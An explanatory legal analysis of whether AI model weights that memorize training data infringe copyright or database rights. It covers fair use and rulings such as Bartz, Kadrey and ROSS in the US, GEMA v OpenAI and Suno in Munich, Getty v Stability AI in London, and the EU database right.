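Even if the weights are a copy, a court will not find infringement if the copying is trivial, or *de minimis*. This usually means the defendant copied very little. Memorizing one short passage of a novel might qualify. A model that has memorized only the novel's copyright notice contains no protected text from the novel.

Courts also consider how noticeable the copied work is. A federal court in New York, for example, found the copying trivial when a film showed a pinball machine in the background of a scene. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this idea to a work that users can't practically get out of a model, even if the model has memorized a lot of it. The argument would be strongest for a company whose product effectively filters out the text, but a publisher of open weights could not rely on such a filter.

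No court has ruled on this argument, and developers shouldn't count on it. Lemley and Cooper cite Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz's study of *de minimis* cases, which found that the defence usually fails.

They also mention that a developer might deny that it deliberately made the copy, because nobody decided that the model should retain a particular book. This argument would be less persuasive if the developer knew that its training methods increased memorization.

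### Fair use

Fair use is likely to matter more. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original.

Cooper and Grimmelmann think it is more appropriate to clear a model of infringement through fair use than to deny that memorized text is a copy. They point to ample precedent for excusing expression that a computer system stores but never shows to users. Lemley and Cooper add that many of the arguments that training is fair use also apply to the weights. If the retained text only helps a model write new and different text, it serves the same purpose as the training copies. One difference is that the model is usually a commercial product or the basis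 of one. The Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince.

In June 2025 two judges in the Northern District of California found that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports.

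*Bartz* is also the ruling that comes closest to excusing copies in the weights, because Alsup found the training fair even assuming the finished models retained compressed copies of the books. But the case involved no infringing outputs, so the ruling offers limited help to a developer whose model will reproduce a novel. It is also less useful for open-weight models, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers and can filter what users see.

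In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but emphasized that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The ruling concerns the copies Meta made for training. Chhabria found that Llama could not generate enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter, so he had no reason to decide how the law treats a novel that a model has memorized in full. Judging by the extraction research, his finding fits most of the plaintiffs' books better than it fits Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

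A federal court in Delaware reached the opposite result in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* in February 2025. ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. It trained the engine on memos that used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court decisions. The court ruled that this was not fair use. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the court found that ROSS's use was commercial and had the same purpose as Westlaw. The nature of the material and the amount used favoured ROSS, but the court rejected the company's argument that the copying was allowed because the headnotes did not appear in the final product.

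*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, by the law professor Matthew Sag (2025), criticized the court for not engaging with seemingly comparable cases, such as those on plagiarism detection and scanning library books for text analysis. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, also ruled against ROSS on fair use.

Neither ROSS ruling is about weights. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists the two questions on appeal: whether copyright protects a short quotation or paraphrase of a judge's holding, and whether fair use covers the headnotes in the training memos, given that the search engine produced only non-infringing outputs. The Third Circuit also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright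 lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

The result still weakens developers' argument that copying is fair if users never see the copied text. ROSS lost even though its product did not output the headnotes. Relying on that argument is especially risky if the developer's product competes with the work it was trained on.

The Copyright Office notes that the frequency of memorization and users' ability to access memorized content may also be relevant to fair use. A downloadable model that produces a whole novel from its first words could replace sales of the book, but a passage that takes a thousand attempts to extract, and a copy of the book to check them against, is unlikely to. A developer could therefore win on such a passage under either Cooper and Grimmelmann's reading or Lemley and Cooper's, but the burden of proof would differ, because the author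 has to prove that the weights are a copy, whereas the developer has to prove fair use.

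## How German, British and EU law treat the weights

On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court I held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of nine German song lyrics. The same chamber of the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026.

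### Nine song lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German collecting society, sued OpenAI's Irish and American companies over lyrics by songwriters such as Herbert Grönemeyer, Reinhard Mey and Kristina Bach. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025, in German), concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained both models on the lyrics.

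GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?", "What is the chorus?" and "Please give me the first verse too". ChatGPT answered without searching the web. Some tests used custom versions of ChatGPT with an instruction describing them as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly. That instruction may have made the model more likely to answer, but it contained no lyrics.

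OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs, and gave the chatbot a riddle to show how easily a user can do that. The riddle had 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath", multiplying 6 by 6, and naming the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. Together, the answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because OpenAI had needed a long series of leading questions to get two lines of each chorus, while GEMA had only asked for the songs by title.

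To decide whether the models had memorized the lyrics, the court compared the originals with the outputs. It ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the texts. The evidence was better for some songs than for others:

| Song | What ChatGPT reproduced |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | Large parts of the lyrics |
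| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus, word for word |
| "36 Grad" | Chorus, word for word |
| "Es schneit" | Chorus, almost word for word |
| "Männer" | First four lines, word for word |

For the last four songs, the chatbot made up other parts of the lyrics. The four lines of "Männer" have only 15 words in German, well short of the 50 tokens that extraction studies typically require. It's still hard to see how a model could reproduce four lines exactly when given only a title without having memorized them.

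The court wrote that the models had taken in the lyrics completely, which goes further than this evidence supports. The result doesn't depend on that statement, because the order forbids copying the lyrics "in whole or in part", and the court found even the four lines of "Männer" original enough to be protected by copyright on their own.

### Why probability values can be a reproduction

EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. This test is close to the US definition of a copy, which also covers works perceived with the help of a machine.

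OpenAI said that its models' parameters reflect relationships and patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The court said it did not need to decide how memorization works or whether "storing" is the right word for it. In its view, it was enough that training had enabled the model to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce the lyrics.

The judges compared the model to familiar file formats. An MP3 file discards the parts of a recording that people can't hear, and EU case law still treats it as a copy. A progressive JPEG scatters the information about a picture throughout the file. The judges therefore reasoned that the model could contain a copy of the lyrics even though the lyrics were spread across many parameters.

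Some scholars argue that a model contains a reproduction of a work only if someone can identify a distinct set of data in the model that corresponds to the work. They base this requirement partly on a 2018 case in which the EU's Court of Justice refused copyright protection for the taste of a cheese spread because taste is too subjective to identify precisely. The Munich court answered that the cheese case was about what counts as a work, and that song lyrics undoubtedly count as works.

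The lyrics were also perceptible, because a user could display them on a screen by asking the chatbot a simple question. The court added that the model could still have contained a copy if the text had been harder to recover, even if recovery had required full access to the model's parameters. This is closer to Cooper and Grimmelmann's reading of US law, which counts any method of reconstruction, than to Lemley and Cooper's test of easy extraction. But the court did not need to rely on the broader reading, because these lyrics would pass either test. A text that comes out once in a thousand attempts would be a harder case.

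The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticizes the judgment, arguing that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction and treated latent statistical representations as fixed copies. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, also asks whether a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" should count as reproduction. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some experts think a model holds only atomized information, which it assembles into a work when prompted.

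The fact that a model assembles its output on demand can't by itself rule out a copy, because a computer also has to assemble a picture from a JPEG file. But the comparison with file formats is imperfect, because an MP3 plays the same song every time, whereas ChatGPT gave four correct lines of "Männer" followed by invented ones. An MP3 that did this would still contain a copy of the four lines, but a court would want to know how reliably it played them. The Munich court had repeated outputs for all nine songs, but it did not require GEMA to show how probable each one was.

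A separate claim that the weights are an adaptation also adds little under German law because, as the court noted, an adaptation in fixed form is always a reproduction too.

### The text and data mining exceptions

Reproducing a work is not infringement if an exception permits the copying. The EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations".

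Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rights holders can't opt out. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, but they may keep copies only as long as the mining requires, and a rights holder can reserve the right to mine a work. OpenAI did not claim to qualify as a research organisation, so its defence depended on Germany's version of Article 4.

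The court accepted that this exception can apply to AI training. The directive aims to encourage new technologies, and the German legislature expressly mentioned machine learning when it implemented the exception. Following a 2024 Hamburg ruling on the LAION image dataset, the judges separated three phases: collecting the training material and converting it into a usable format, training the model, and making the model available for use. The exception covers copies the developer needs for the first phase. The court held that it did not cover the memorized lyrics, which arose in the second.

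Its argument starts from the purpose of the exception. Mining extracts information that copyright doesn't protect, such as rules of grammar and relationships between words. Copies that only prepare for this analysis do little harm to authors, so the law requires no payment for them. A lyric that remains in the finished model serves no further analysis, and users can get it from the model instead of from a licensed source, so the reason for allowing the copy without payment no longer applies.

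OpenAI weakened its own position by describing regurgitation as a "rare bug" and saying it had not designed its models to regenerate training data. The court concluded that if OpenAI had made these copies by accident, it could not have made them for the purpose of mining.

The directive permits reproductions "for the purposes of" mining, but a copy in a finished model remains there long after the mining is over. This counts against the argument a developer could make that training is the analysis, the weights are its result, and an occasional memorized text is an unavoidable by-product. The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because authors would then bear the risk of a fault in the developer's technology without compensation.

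Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) treats the judgment as favorable to training in general, because it confirms that the exceptions apply as long as the model doesn't memorize. The judgment does confirm this, but a developer can't easily meet that condition. The court wrote that if current technology can't prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted material at all. No known method reliably prevents memorization, so a higher court that took this passage literally could leave very little of the exception for large language models.

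On a narrower reading, a developer loses the exception only for the works its model has memorized, and it may not learn which works those are until somebody extracts them. An opt-out makes no difference for these works. GEMA had reserved its members' rights, but the court's reasoning would apply equally to a songwriter who had not.

OpenAI tried two other defences. It compared the lyrics to incidental items in the background of a larger work, and the court replied that a training dataset is not a work. It also argued that rights holders had implicitly consented by letting the lyrics appear online. German courts have accepted a similar argument for thumbnails in image search, but the Munich judges did not think songwriters had to expect AI training.

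### The orders against OpenAI

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers. Each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI must also disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and it is liable for damages. The court rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

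It found that OpenAI had acted at least negligently, because the company had known since 2021 that its models memorize training data. One of the researchers who extracted passages from GPT-2 that year worked at OpenAI, and the company had confirmed that the passages came from its training data. OpenAI asked for six months to comply. The judges refused, since GEMA had sent a warning letter a year earlier and OpenAI had said it could train a new model in six months. (Whether a developer can remove one song from an existing model is a separate technical problem.)

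The judges acknowledged that no higher court had settled the scope of the reproduction right and the mining exceptions, and that there was no clear majority view among scholars. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

### Six songs in GEMA v Suno

GEMA took the same approach to music in its case against Suno. Suno denied that its model contained or stored the training data, and said the model represented only mathematical patterns. Suno also argued that copyright did not protect the six works in dispute and that nobody could recognize them in the outputs.

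On 31 July 2026, the Munich court largely ruled for GEMA against Suno, building on its reasoning in the OpenAI case. The comparison with lossy formats such as MP3 applies easily to a music generator, but similarity is harder to judge. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*, the judges did their own musicological analysis.

The court prohibited four acts, including storing the six works in the model "as parameters or other data structures", in PPC Land's words, and offering that model in Germany. A developer could therefore infringe by making a model available even if no user asked for one of the songs. In the OpenAI case, the same chamber had already held that a company makes a work available to the public if users can retrieve it. This reasoning could be a serious problem for anyone who publishes open weights containing memorized works, although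 neither case involved an open-weight model.

The court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls this the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. Conventus Law explains that the judges based their jurisdiction on a venue rule for collecting societies and then applied US copyright law. Under EU rules on cross-border disputes, a court applies the copyright law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. GEMA sought protection against copying in the United States, so the German court had to decide whether that copying was fair use.

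The court decided that it was not. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that the judges distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two 2025 rulings for developers, because the models in those cases had largely not reproduced the training material for users. Suno's model had responded to simple prompts with songs substantially similar to the originals.

This is a fair description of the American rulings. An American court might still disagree with the Munich judges, because US fair use also depends on evidence of market harm, and a judge might excuse the training copies while holding Suno liable for particular outputs. US courts are free to ignore the German ruling. One of them may consider Suno's training in the musician Tony Justice's suit against the company in Massachusetts.

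Suno had argued that the outputs came primarily from GEMA's own prompts, according to the law firm CMS. Critics also object that the prompts included the songs' full lyrics. If they did, the words in the outputs are no more evidence of memorization than ChatGPT's repetition of the *Star Trek* parody was.

The objection weakens GEMA's evidence about the melodies much less than its evidence about the words, because a page of lyrics does not contain the tune. Lyrics do give a model the rhythm and the length of the lines, which narrows down the melodies that would fit. A good control would be to enter the lyrics of songs released after the model was trained and check how close the generated melodies come to the real ones. If they are close only for songs in the training data, the model has memorized the melodies.

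The judgment is not final, and Suno said it would explore its options, including an appeal. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) adds that the court held Suno, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs, and that complying with the EU's AI Act is no defence to a copyright claim.

### What was left of Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, first brought a much broader case against Stability AI than the one the High Court decided. It claimed that Stability AI had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, that the model's outputs infringed its copyright, and that the company had infringed its database right and trade marks.

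UK copyright covers only acts in the UK. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It abandoned the claims about training and outputs, which also ended its database claim. The remaining copyright claim was about the weights, which Stability AI had made available in the UK after training the model elsewhere.

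Getty called this secondary infringement. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 distinguishes between people who make unlawful copies and people who deal in them. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that sections 22 and 23 are aimed at later dealings in those copies. They apply to anyone who imports, possesses or distributes an "article" that is an "infringing copy" and knows or has reason to believe that it is one. A typical case would be a shop that imports pirated DVDs.

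Stability AI argued that a model is not an article, because the word refers to physical objects. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this and held that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). This part of the ruling helps rights holders, because otherwise a developer could avoid the Act by offering a download instead of a disc.

### An argument from how the weights came about

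Getty still had to show that the weights were an infringing copy. Under section 27(3) of the Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". The court therefore treats the article as if it had been made in the UK, so that people can't avoid British copyright by pressing pirated DVDs in a country that permits it.

Applied to Stable Diffusion, Getty's argument went roughly as follows:

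1. Training the model required copying Getty's photographs.
2. If Stability AI had trained it in the UK, that copying would have infringed.
3. Making the weights in the UK would therefore have infringed.
4. The weights are an infringing copy, whether or not they contain any photographs.

Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* stresses that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion was itself a copy of Getty's works or stored copies of them. Research on Stable Diffusion did not entirely rule out such a claim, since Carlini and Hayes's team had recovered some memorized images from the model. But Getty would have had to find its own photographs in the model to claim memorization.

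Getty's argument is the closest any European case has come to the derivative work theory that Kadrey lost on in California. Kadrey argued that the Llama weights infringed because Meta had based them on his book, and Getty argued that the Stable Diffusion weights infringed because making them involved its photographs. Neither theory required anyone to recover a work from a model, so each would have given a claim to the owner of practically every work in the training data.

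Getty had better statutory text to rely on than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. The judge in *Kadrey* could find no sense in which the Llama models recast or adapted a novel, but section 27(3) expressly refers to an article's making. The Act also defines "infringing copy" separately, so Getty could argue that the term need not have the ordinary meaning of "copy".

The judge disagreed, holding that an article is not an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. Training on Getty's photographs had changed the weights, but the finished weights did not store the photographs.

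Suppose a student abroad photocopies a library book without permission, uses the photocopies to write an essay that quotes nothing from the book, and brings the essay to London. Making the photocopies in London would have infringed copyright. A broad reading of "making" the essay would include this preparation, so the essay would be an infringing copy of the book. It would be odd for Parliament to have intended this result, which the judge's reading avoids.

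Her reading weakens protection for rights holders, however. At the time of the trial, the UK had no general exception for commercial data mining, so a company that trained a model there without licences took a considerable legal risk. Under the ruling, it could train the same model abroad and offer the weights in Britain if they contained no copies. Parliament wrote section 27(3) to stop importers from escaping liability this way, but it was thinking of articles that reproduce a work, and the section doesn't fit a product that may reproduce nothing.

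### Getty's appeal

In December 2025, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point. She thought it had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other intangible articles such as software (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). Getty argues that an infringing copy does not have to involve an actual copy.

The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have published a judgment by early December.

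Getty withdrew its main copyright case and the court did not rule on it, according to the judge's order as reported in Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal therefore has no reason to decide whether training a model in the UK infringes copyright. It is also unlikely to decide when memorized material makes a model a copy, because Getty never made that claim.

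If Getty wins, any model trained abroad on unlicensed works might be an infringing copy in the UK, and the dispute would then be about what the distributor knew. If Getty loses, British rights holders will need to show that their works are in the weights, much as GEMA did in Munich.

### What the Advocate General said in Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle much of the German dispute, because its interpretation of "reproduction" and of the mining exceptions binds courts in every member state. Its first case on generative AI is Like Company v Google, in which a Hungarian news publisher sued Google Ireland over its Gemini chatbot. A Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

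Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommends in his opinion of 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*) that it not answer the two questions about training. He considers them hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In his view, training also falls outside the EU's special right for press publishers, which covers only online uses of their publications.

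He discusses training anyway, warning that some of his views are provisional. He concludes that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. Under that heading, he first discusses the copies made before and during training, then "the trained model in itself".

Szpunar then asks whether the text and data mining exception covers these reproductions. EU copyright exceptions must pass a "three-step test". They may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's interests. He sees no reason in the test to interpret the exception differently, and finds neither a conflict with normal exploitation nor unreasonable harm. This favours developers on training in general. The Munich court also accepted that the exception applies to training, but thought that memorized lyrics damaged their authors'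 ability to exploit them.

His discussion of the trained model can have only limited influence in that dispute, because it concerns the part of the case that he thinks the Court should not decide. Both sides can find support in it, but the Munich Higher Regional Court doesn't have to follow it.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that answers Gemini produces after retrieving articles from the web can infringe if they let readers skip the article or if the chatbot gets past a paywall, though facts remain free for anyone to use. Retrieval takes place after training and doesn't change the weights, so a publisher could win on this point without showing that the model had memorized any article.

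EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) notes that Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had already urged the Court to be cautious because the facts in the Hungarian reference were "murky". If the Court takes Szpunar's advice, it will leave the status of weights for a later case. OpenAI's appeal in Munich would be a natural candidate, since nobody disputes that OpenAI trained on the lyrics and the parties have argued in detail about memorization. The Higher Regional Court there could refer the question to the Court in Luxembourg.

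### How far Munich and London disagree

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, in London, treated the weights as the product of patterns learned in training, while the Munich judges said it did not matter whether one called them that. Both courts still asked whether the model contained the copyrighted work. GEMA persuaded the Munich court that it did by producing outputs from the model. Getty did not argue in London that the model contained its works, so the judge had no such evidence to weigh.

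Much of the difference therefore comes from pleading and evidence. If GEMA had argued only that OpenAI trained on the lyrics, the Munich court's reasoning would have given it no claim over the weights. The court distinguished extracting information from reproducing works, which assumes that training does not always leave a copy in the model. If Getty had shown that simple prompts produced near-exact copies of its photographs, the High Court would have faced a question it has not answered. UK law treats storing a work electronically as copying, so an English judge could accept much of the Munich court's reasoning.

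The works also differ. Well-known lyrics are more likely to be memorized than most of Getty's photographs because they probably appear on far more websites. A fair test could therefore consistently find memorized lyrics in GPT-4 but none of a particular photographer's pictures in Stable Diffusion.

The cases also differ over the location of training partly because of how the claimants pleaded them. GEMA asked a German court to apply US law to Suno's training in the United States. Getty relied on UK law and dropped its training claim when it could not show that the training took place in Britain. English courts can hear claims under foreign copyright law, as the UK Supreme Court held in 2011 in a dispute over *Star Wars* stormtrooper helmets, but Getty has instead pursued Stability AI in the United States.

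German and UK law still differ in some ways. A developer in Germany can rely on the EU text and data mining exception for many of its training copies, but UK law had no equivalent for commercial developers at the time of the Getty trial. To establish secondary infringement, an English claimant has to prove that the distributor knew or had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy. GEMA did not have to prove knowledge to get an order against OpenAI, although the court also found OpenAI negligent.

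A claim by J. K. Rowling over Llama 3.1 70B and her first *Harry Potter* book would be a better test of English law. Making those weights in the UK would have involved copying the novel, as Getty's reading of section 27(3) requires, and she could argue that the weights contain it, as the judge's reading requires. The court would have to decide whether a model stores text that it can reliably regenerate. Meta would also find it harder to deny that, once researchers published their results on the book in May 2025, it had reason to believe that the model stored the novel.

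## Whether database rights reach the weights

Copyright gives little protection to a company that sells facts, such as which drugs are dangerous to combine. In the EU, such a company may have a separate right against anyone who takes a substantial part of its database. That right could apply to models that copyright doesn't cover, because it protects the facts as well as their wording.

### Two protections for databases

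The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996) defines a database as a collection of "independent works, data or other materials" that are arranged systematically or methodically and can be accessed individually. The directive protects databases in two ways.

EU copyright protects the selection or arrangement of a database's contents if this is the author's own intellectual creation, but it does not protect the contents themselves. Few useful databases qualify. Advocate General Szpunar explained why in his opinion in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), a case before the EU's Court of Justice. Users want a database to be as complete as possible and in an obvious order, such as alphabetical, which leaves little room for originality. This copyright is also hard to assert against weights, because the owner would have to show that the model retained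 the original selection or arrangement, and not just some of the entries.

The second is usually called the sui generis right ("of its own kind"), or simply the database right. It belongs to a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, and it applies whether or not copyright protects them. The maker can prohibit two acts:

- Extraction is the permanent or temporary transfer of all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium "by any means or in any form".
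- Re-utilisation is making all or a substantial part of the contents available to the public.

The database right lasts 15 years, but a substantial new investment starts a new term, so a database that its maker keeps updating may never lose protection. Only makers from the EU have the right, and the UK kept its own version for British makers when it left the EU. Boiko (2026) notes in *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union* that the international copyright treaties protect original compilations but don't include this right.

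Under database rights, a developer performs "extraction" when it copies a database to its own server, perhaps months before the model exists. The developer can therefore be liable even if no researcher can extract a single entry in the machine learning sense, by prompting the model.

### Which databases qualify

Suppose a publisher in Vienna sells access to a database of 40,000 drug interactions. Its pharmacists read clinical studies, record what happens when patients combine two drugs, and recheck the entries every year. A developer buys a subscription, copies every entry, and trains a model that answers questions doctors used to answer by searching the database. When researchers test the model, it reproduces only 200 entries, or 0.5 percent, word for word.

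The publisher first has to show the right kind of investment. The leading case is *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, which was decided together with three cases about football fixture lists and summarized in the European Court of Justice's press release of 9 November 2004. The Court held that investment in "obtaining" contents includes the cost of finding and collecting existing material, but not the cost of creating it. The fixture lists were not protected because the football leagues decide who plays whom and when, so they don't have to look for that information.

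The Vienna publisher is in a much better position than the leagues. Drug interactions exist whether or not anyone records them, and the pharmacists find the evidence in other people's studies. If the publisher ran its own clinical trials, the developer could argue that the cost of the trials went into creating data.

Many sources of training data fall between these examples. TechRadar's *Mumsnet is launching a legal complaint against OpenAI for scraping its content* reports that the British parenting forum, which holds over six billion words, included a database claim in its complaint. Mumsnet's members wrote the posts, so the company would have to base that claim on what it spent collecting, checking and presenting them.

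A Danish court accepted an argument of this kind in October 2025, as BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData* describes. Landlords type their own advertisements into BoligPortal, a rental housing website, but the company checks the details against public registers and phones landlords to confirm them. The court held that BoligPortal's database was protected and that ReData, a property data company, had infringed BoligPortal's right by scraping it. An appeal court later lifted the injunction for a different reason.

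### How much the model took

The Court of Justice judges whether a part of a database is substantial by its quantity, meaning its volume as a share of the whole, or by its quality, meaning the scale of the investment in it. A small part can therefore be substantial if it was expensive to collect or verify. The part's usefulness to the person who takes it doesn't matter. William Hill needed the names of the horses in each race to run its betting website, but it won because the Horseracing Board had made no investment in that information beyond the cost of creating it.

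The developer copied all 40,000 entries to its server, which is plainly a substantial part. The 0.5 percent of the database that the model reproduces word for word is a poor measure of how much the weights contain, because the right covers the database's contents. If the database records that one drug doubles the blood level of another, a model that outputs the same fact in different words still provides that content. Tests of verbatim memorization, which matter so much in copyright cases, can therefore greatly understate how much of a database ended up in a model.

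Counting every correct answer would overstate how much the model took from the drug-interaction database, because the model also trained on medical journals and package leaflets. It could work out some interactions from general pharmacology. For example, if it has learned that one drug blocks a liver enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down another drug, it can predict that the second drug will build up in the blood.

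A better test would compare the model with a second model trained on the same data without the database. Suppose the first model gives the database's answer for 30,000 entries and the second for 26,000. The difference of 4,000 entries, or 10 percent of the database, is a reasonable estimate of what the database added. The directive sets no percentage threshold for a substantial part, so a court would have to decide whether 10 percent is enough. If most of the 4,000 are rare interactions that took the pharmacists weeks to confirm, the publisher could also argue that they are qualitatively substantial.

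Training a twin of a large model is very expensive. A cheaper way to prove copying is to plant false entries. BoligPortal created 12 advertisements with made-up details, which soon appeared on ReData's platform. The Vienna publisher could add interactions between drugs that don't exist. If the model reproduces them, its training data very probably included the database or a copy of it. But a dozen planted entries would be weak evidence of how many real entries the model retained.

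### When the taking happens

Copying the database for training is the clearest case of extraction. In *CV-Online*, the company Melons ran a search engine that regularly copied job websites, including CV-Online's, to its own server and let visitors search the copies for job advertisements. The CJEU held that this transferred the contents to another medium. A developer who downloads a database for training does the same. The definition of extraction includes temporary transfers, so the working copies made during training count too.

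Whether the contents are transferred again, into the finished weights, is much less certain. The phrase "by any means or in any form" favours the publisher. The Munich court interpreted similarly broad wording in copyright law when it ruled against Suno. Conventus Law reports that the court rejected the argument that a copy requires a stable, addressable storage state, and thought that full access to the parameters would meet that requirement anyway. A court could reason the same way about a database. But the phrase describes how contents are transferred, and the publisher still has to show that they were. If the twin model answers questions about drug interactions just as well, there is no sign that the weights contain anything taken from the database.

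The developer may have done the copying and training outside Europe, so the publisher may need a claim over the finished model even if the download was clearly an extraction. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), the Court of Justice held that when a company sends data from a server in one country to users it targets in another, it re-utilises the data in the users' country. Offering the model to Austrian doctors could therefore infringe in Austria, but only if the model gives them a substantial part of the database's contents.

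### Whether the investment is at risk

*CV-Online* added the condition that the maker can prohibit extraction or re-utilisation only if the act puts at risk the maker's chance of recovering its investment through the normal operation of the database. The Court wanted to balance the maker's interest against that of users and competitors, who need access to information to create new products. It noted that search engines like Melons's also make information easier to find. Derclaye and Husovec call the judgment "seminal" in *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0*. It does not bind English courts, because it came after the UK left the EU.

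This condition makes the database right depend on what a model is for, which is unusual in this area of law. The publisher would probably have no claim over a model that trained on the same 40,000 entries but only writes computer code, because that model does not compete directly with the Vienna database as a medical assistant does.

The publisher's best argument relies on *Innoweb* (2013), where the Court held that a search engine re-utilised a database by letting people search it without visiting the maker's website, which deprived the maker of income. The publisher can argue that the medical model does the same, because doctors who can ask the model have little reason to pay for the database. It doesn't matter that the developer's program processed the entries instead of simply storing them. In *Directmedia* (2008), the Court held that consulting a university's list of poems on screen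 and choosing poems one at a time could count as extraction.

The developer's best argument is that the right does not give anyone a monopoly on facts. Anybody may read the same studies and compile a rival database, and the Court accepted in *British Horseracing Board* that merely consulting a database is not extraction. A pharmacist who has used the Vienna database for years and now answers questions from memory does not infringe the right. On this view, the publisher is losing subscribers because of the model's knowledge of pharmacology, much of which came from other sources, and the right does not protect against such competition.

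The pharmacist comparison is weaker than it looks, because no pharmacist memorizes thousands of entries and repeats them to doctors across Europe. But the developer is right that the publisher must connect its losses to contents that came from the database. The publisher has a serious claim over the weights if the twin test shows a difference of 4,000 entries, but probably has a claim only over the download if the difference is 40.

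The publisher could also rely on Article 7(5), which prohibits repeated and systematic taking of insubstantial parts. Each answer from the model might reveal only one entry, but thousands of answers could add up to much of the database. William Hill avoided liability under this rule because its daily use of racing data could never have reconstituted the Horseracing Board's whole database. A model that can reproduce most of the entries would be harder to defend on that ground, though the publisher would still have to show that the answers came from its database.

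### The mining exceptions

The EU's text and data mining exceptions apply to the database right as well as to copyright. The developer had lawful access through its subscription, so the exceptions could excuse the Vienna download unless the publisher had reserved its rights.

BoligPortal's privacy policy prohibited scraping, and the first court accepted this as a sufficient reservation because the policy was an ordinary web page that a machine could read. In May 2026 the Danish Eastern High Court disagreed. According to HLC's *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, the court required a reservation that scraping software can interpret and act on, and it lifted the injunction. A further appeal is pending. The Vienna publisher may be safer, because the preamble to the 2019 copyright directive allows reservations in contracts for material that is not publicly available online.

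The exceptions permit reproduction and extraction but not re-utilisation, so they would not excuse a developer whose model makes a substantial part of the database available to the public, even if the download was lawful.

### Getty's database claim

Getty Images' database right claims against Stability AI could have let an English court apply that right to an AI model. The claims essentially mirrored Getty's copyright claims about training and outputs, according to Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI*. They failed with the copyright claims because Getty could not show that any training took place in the UK.

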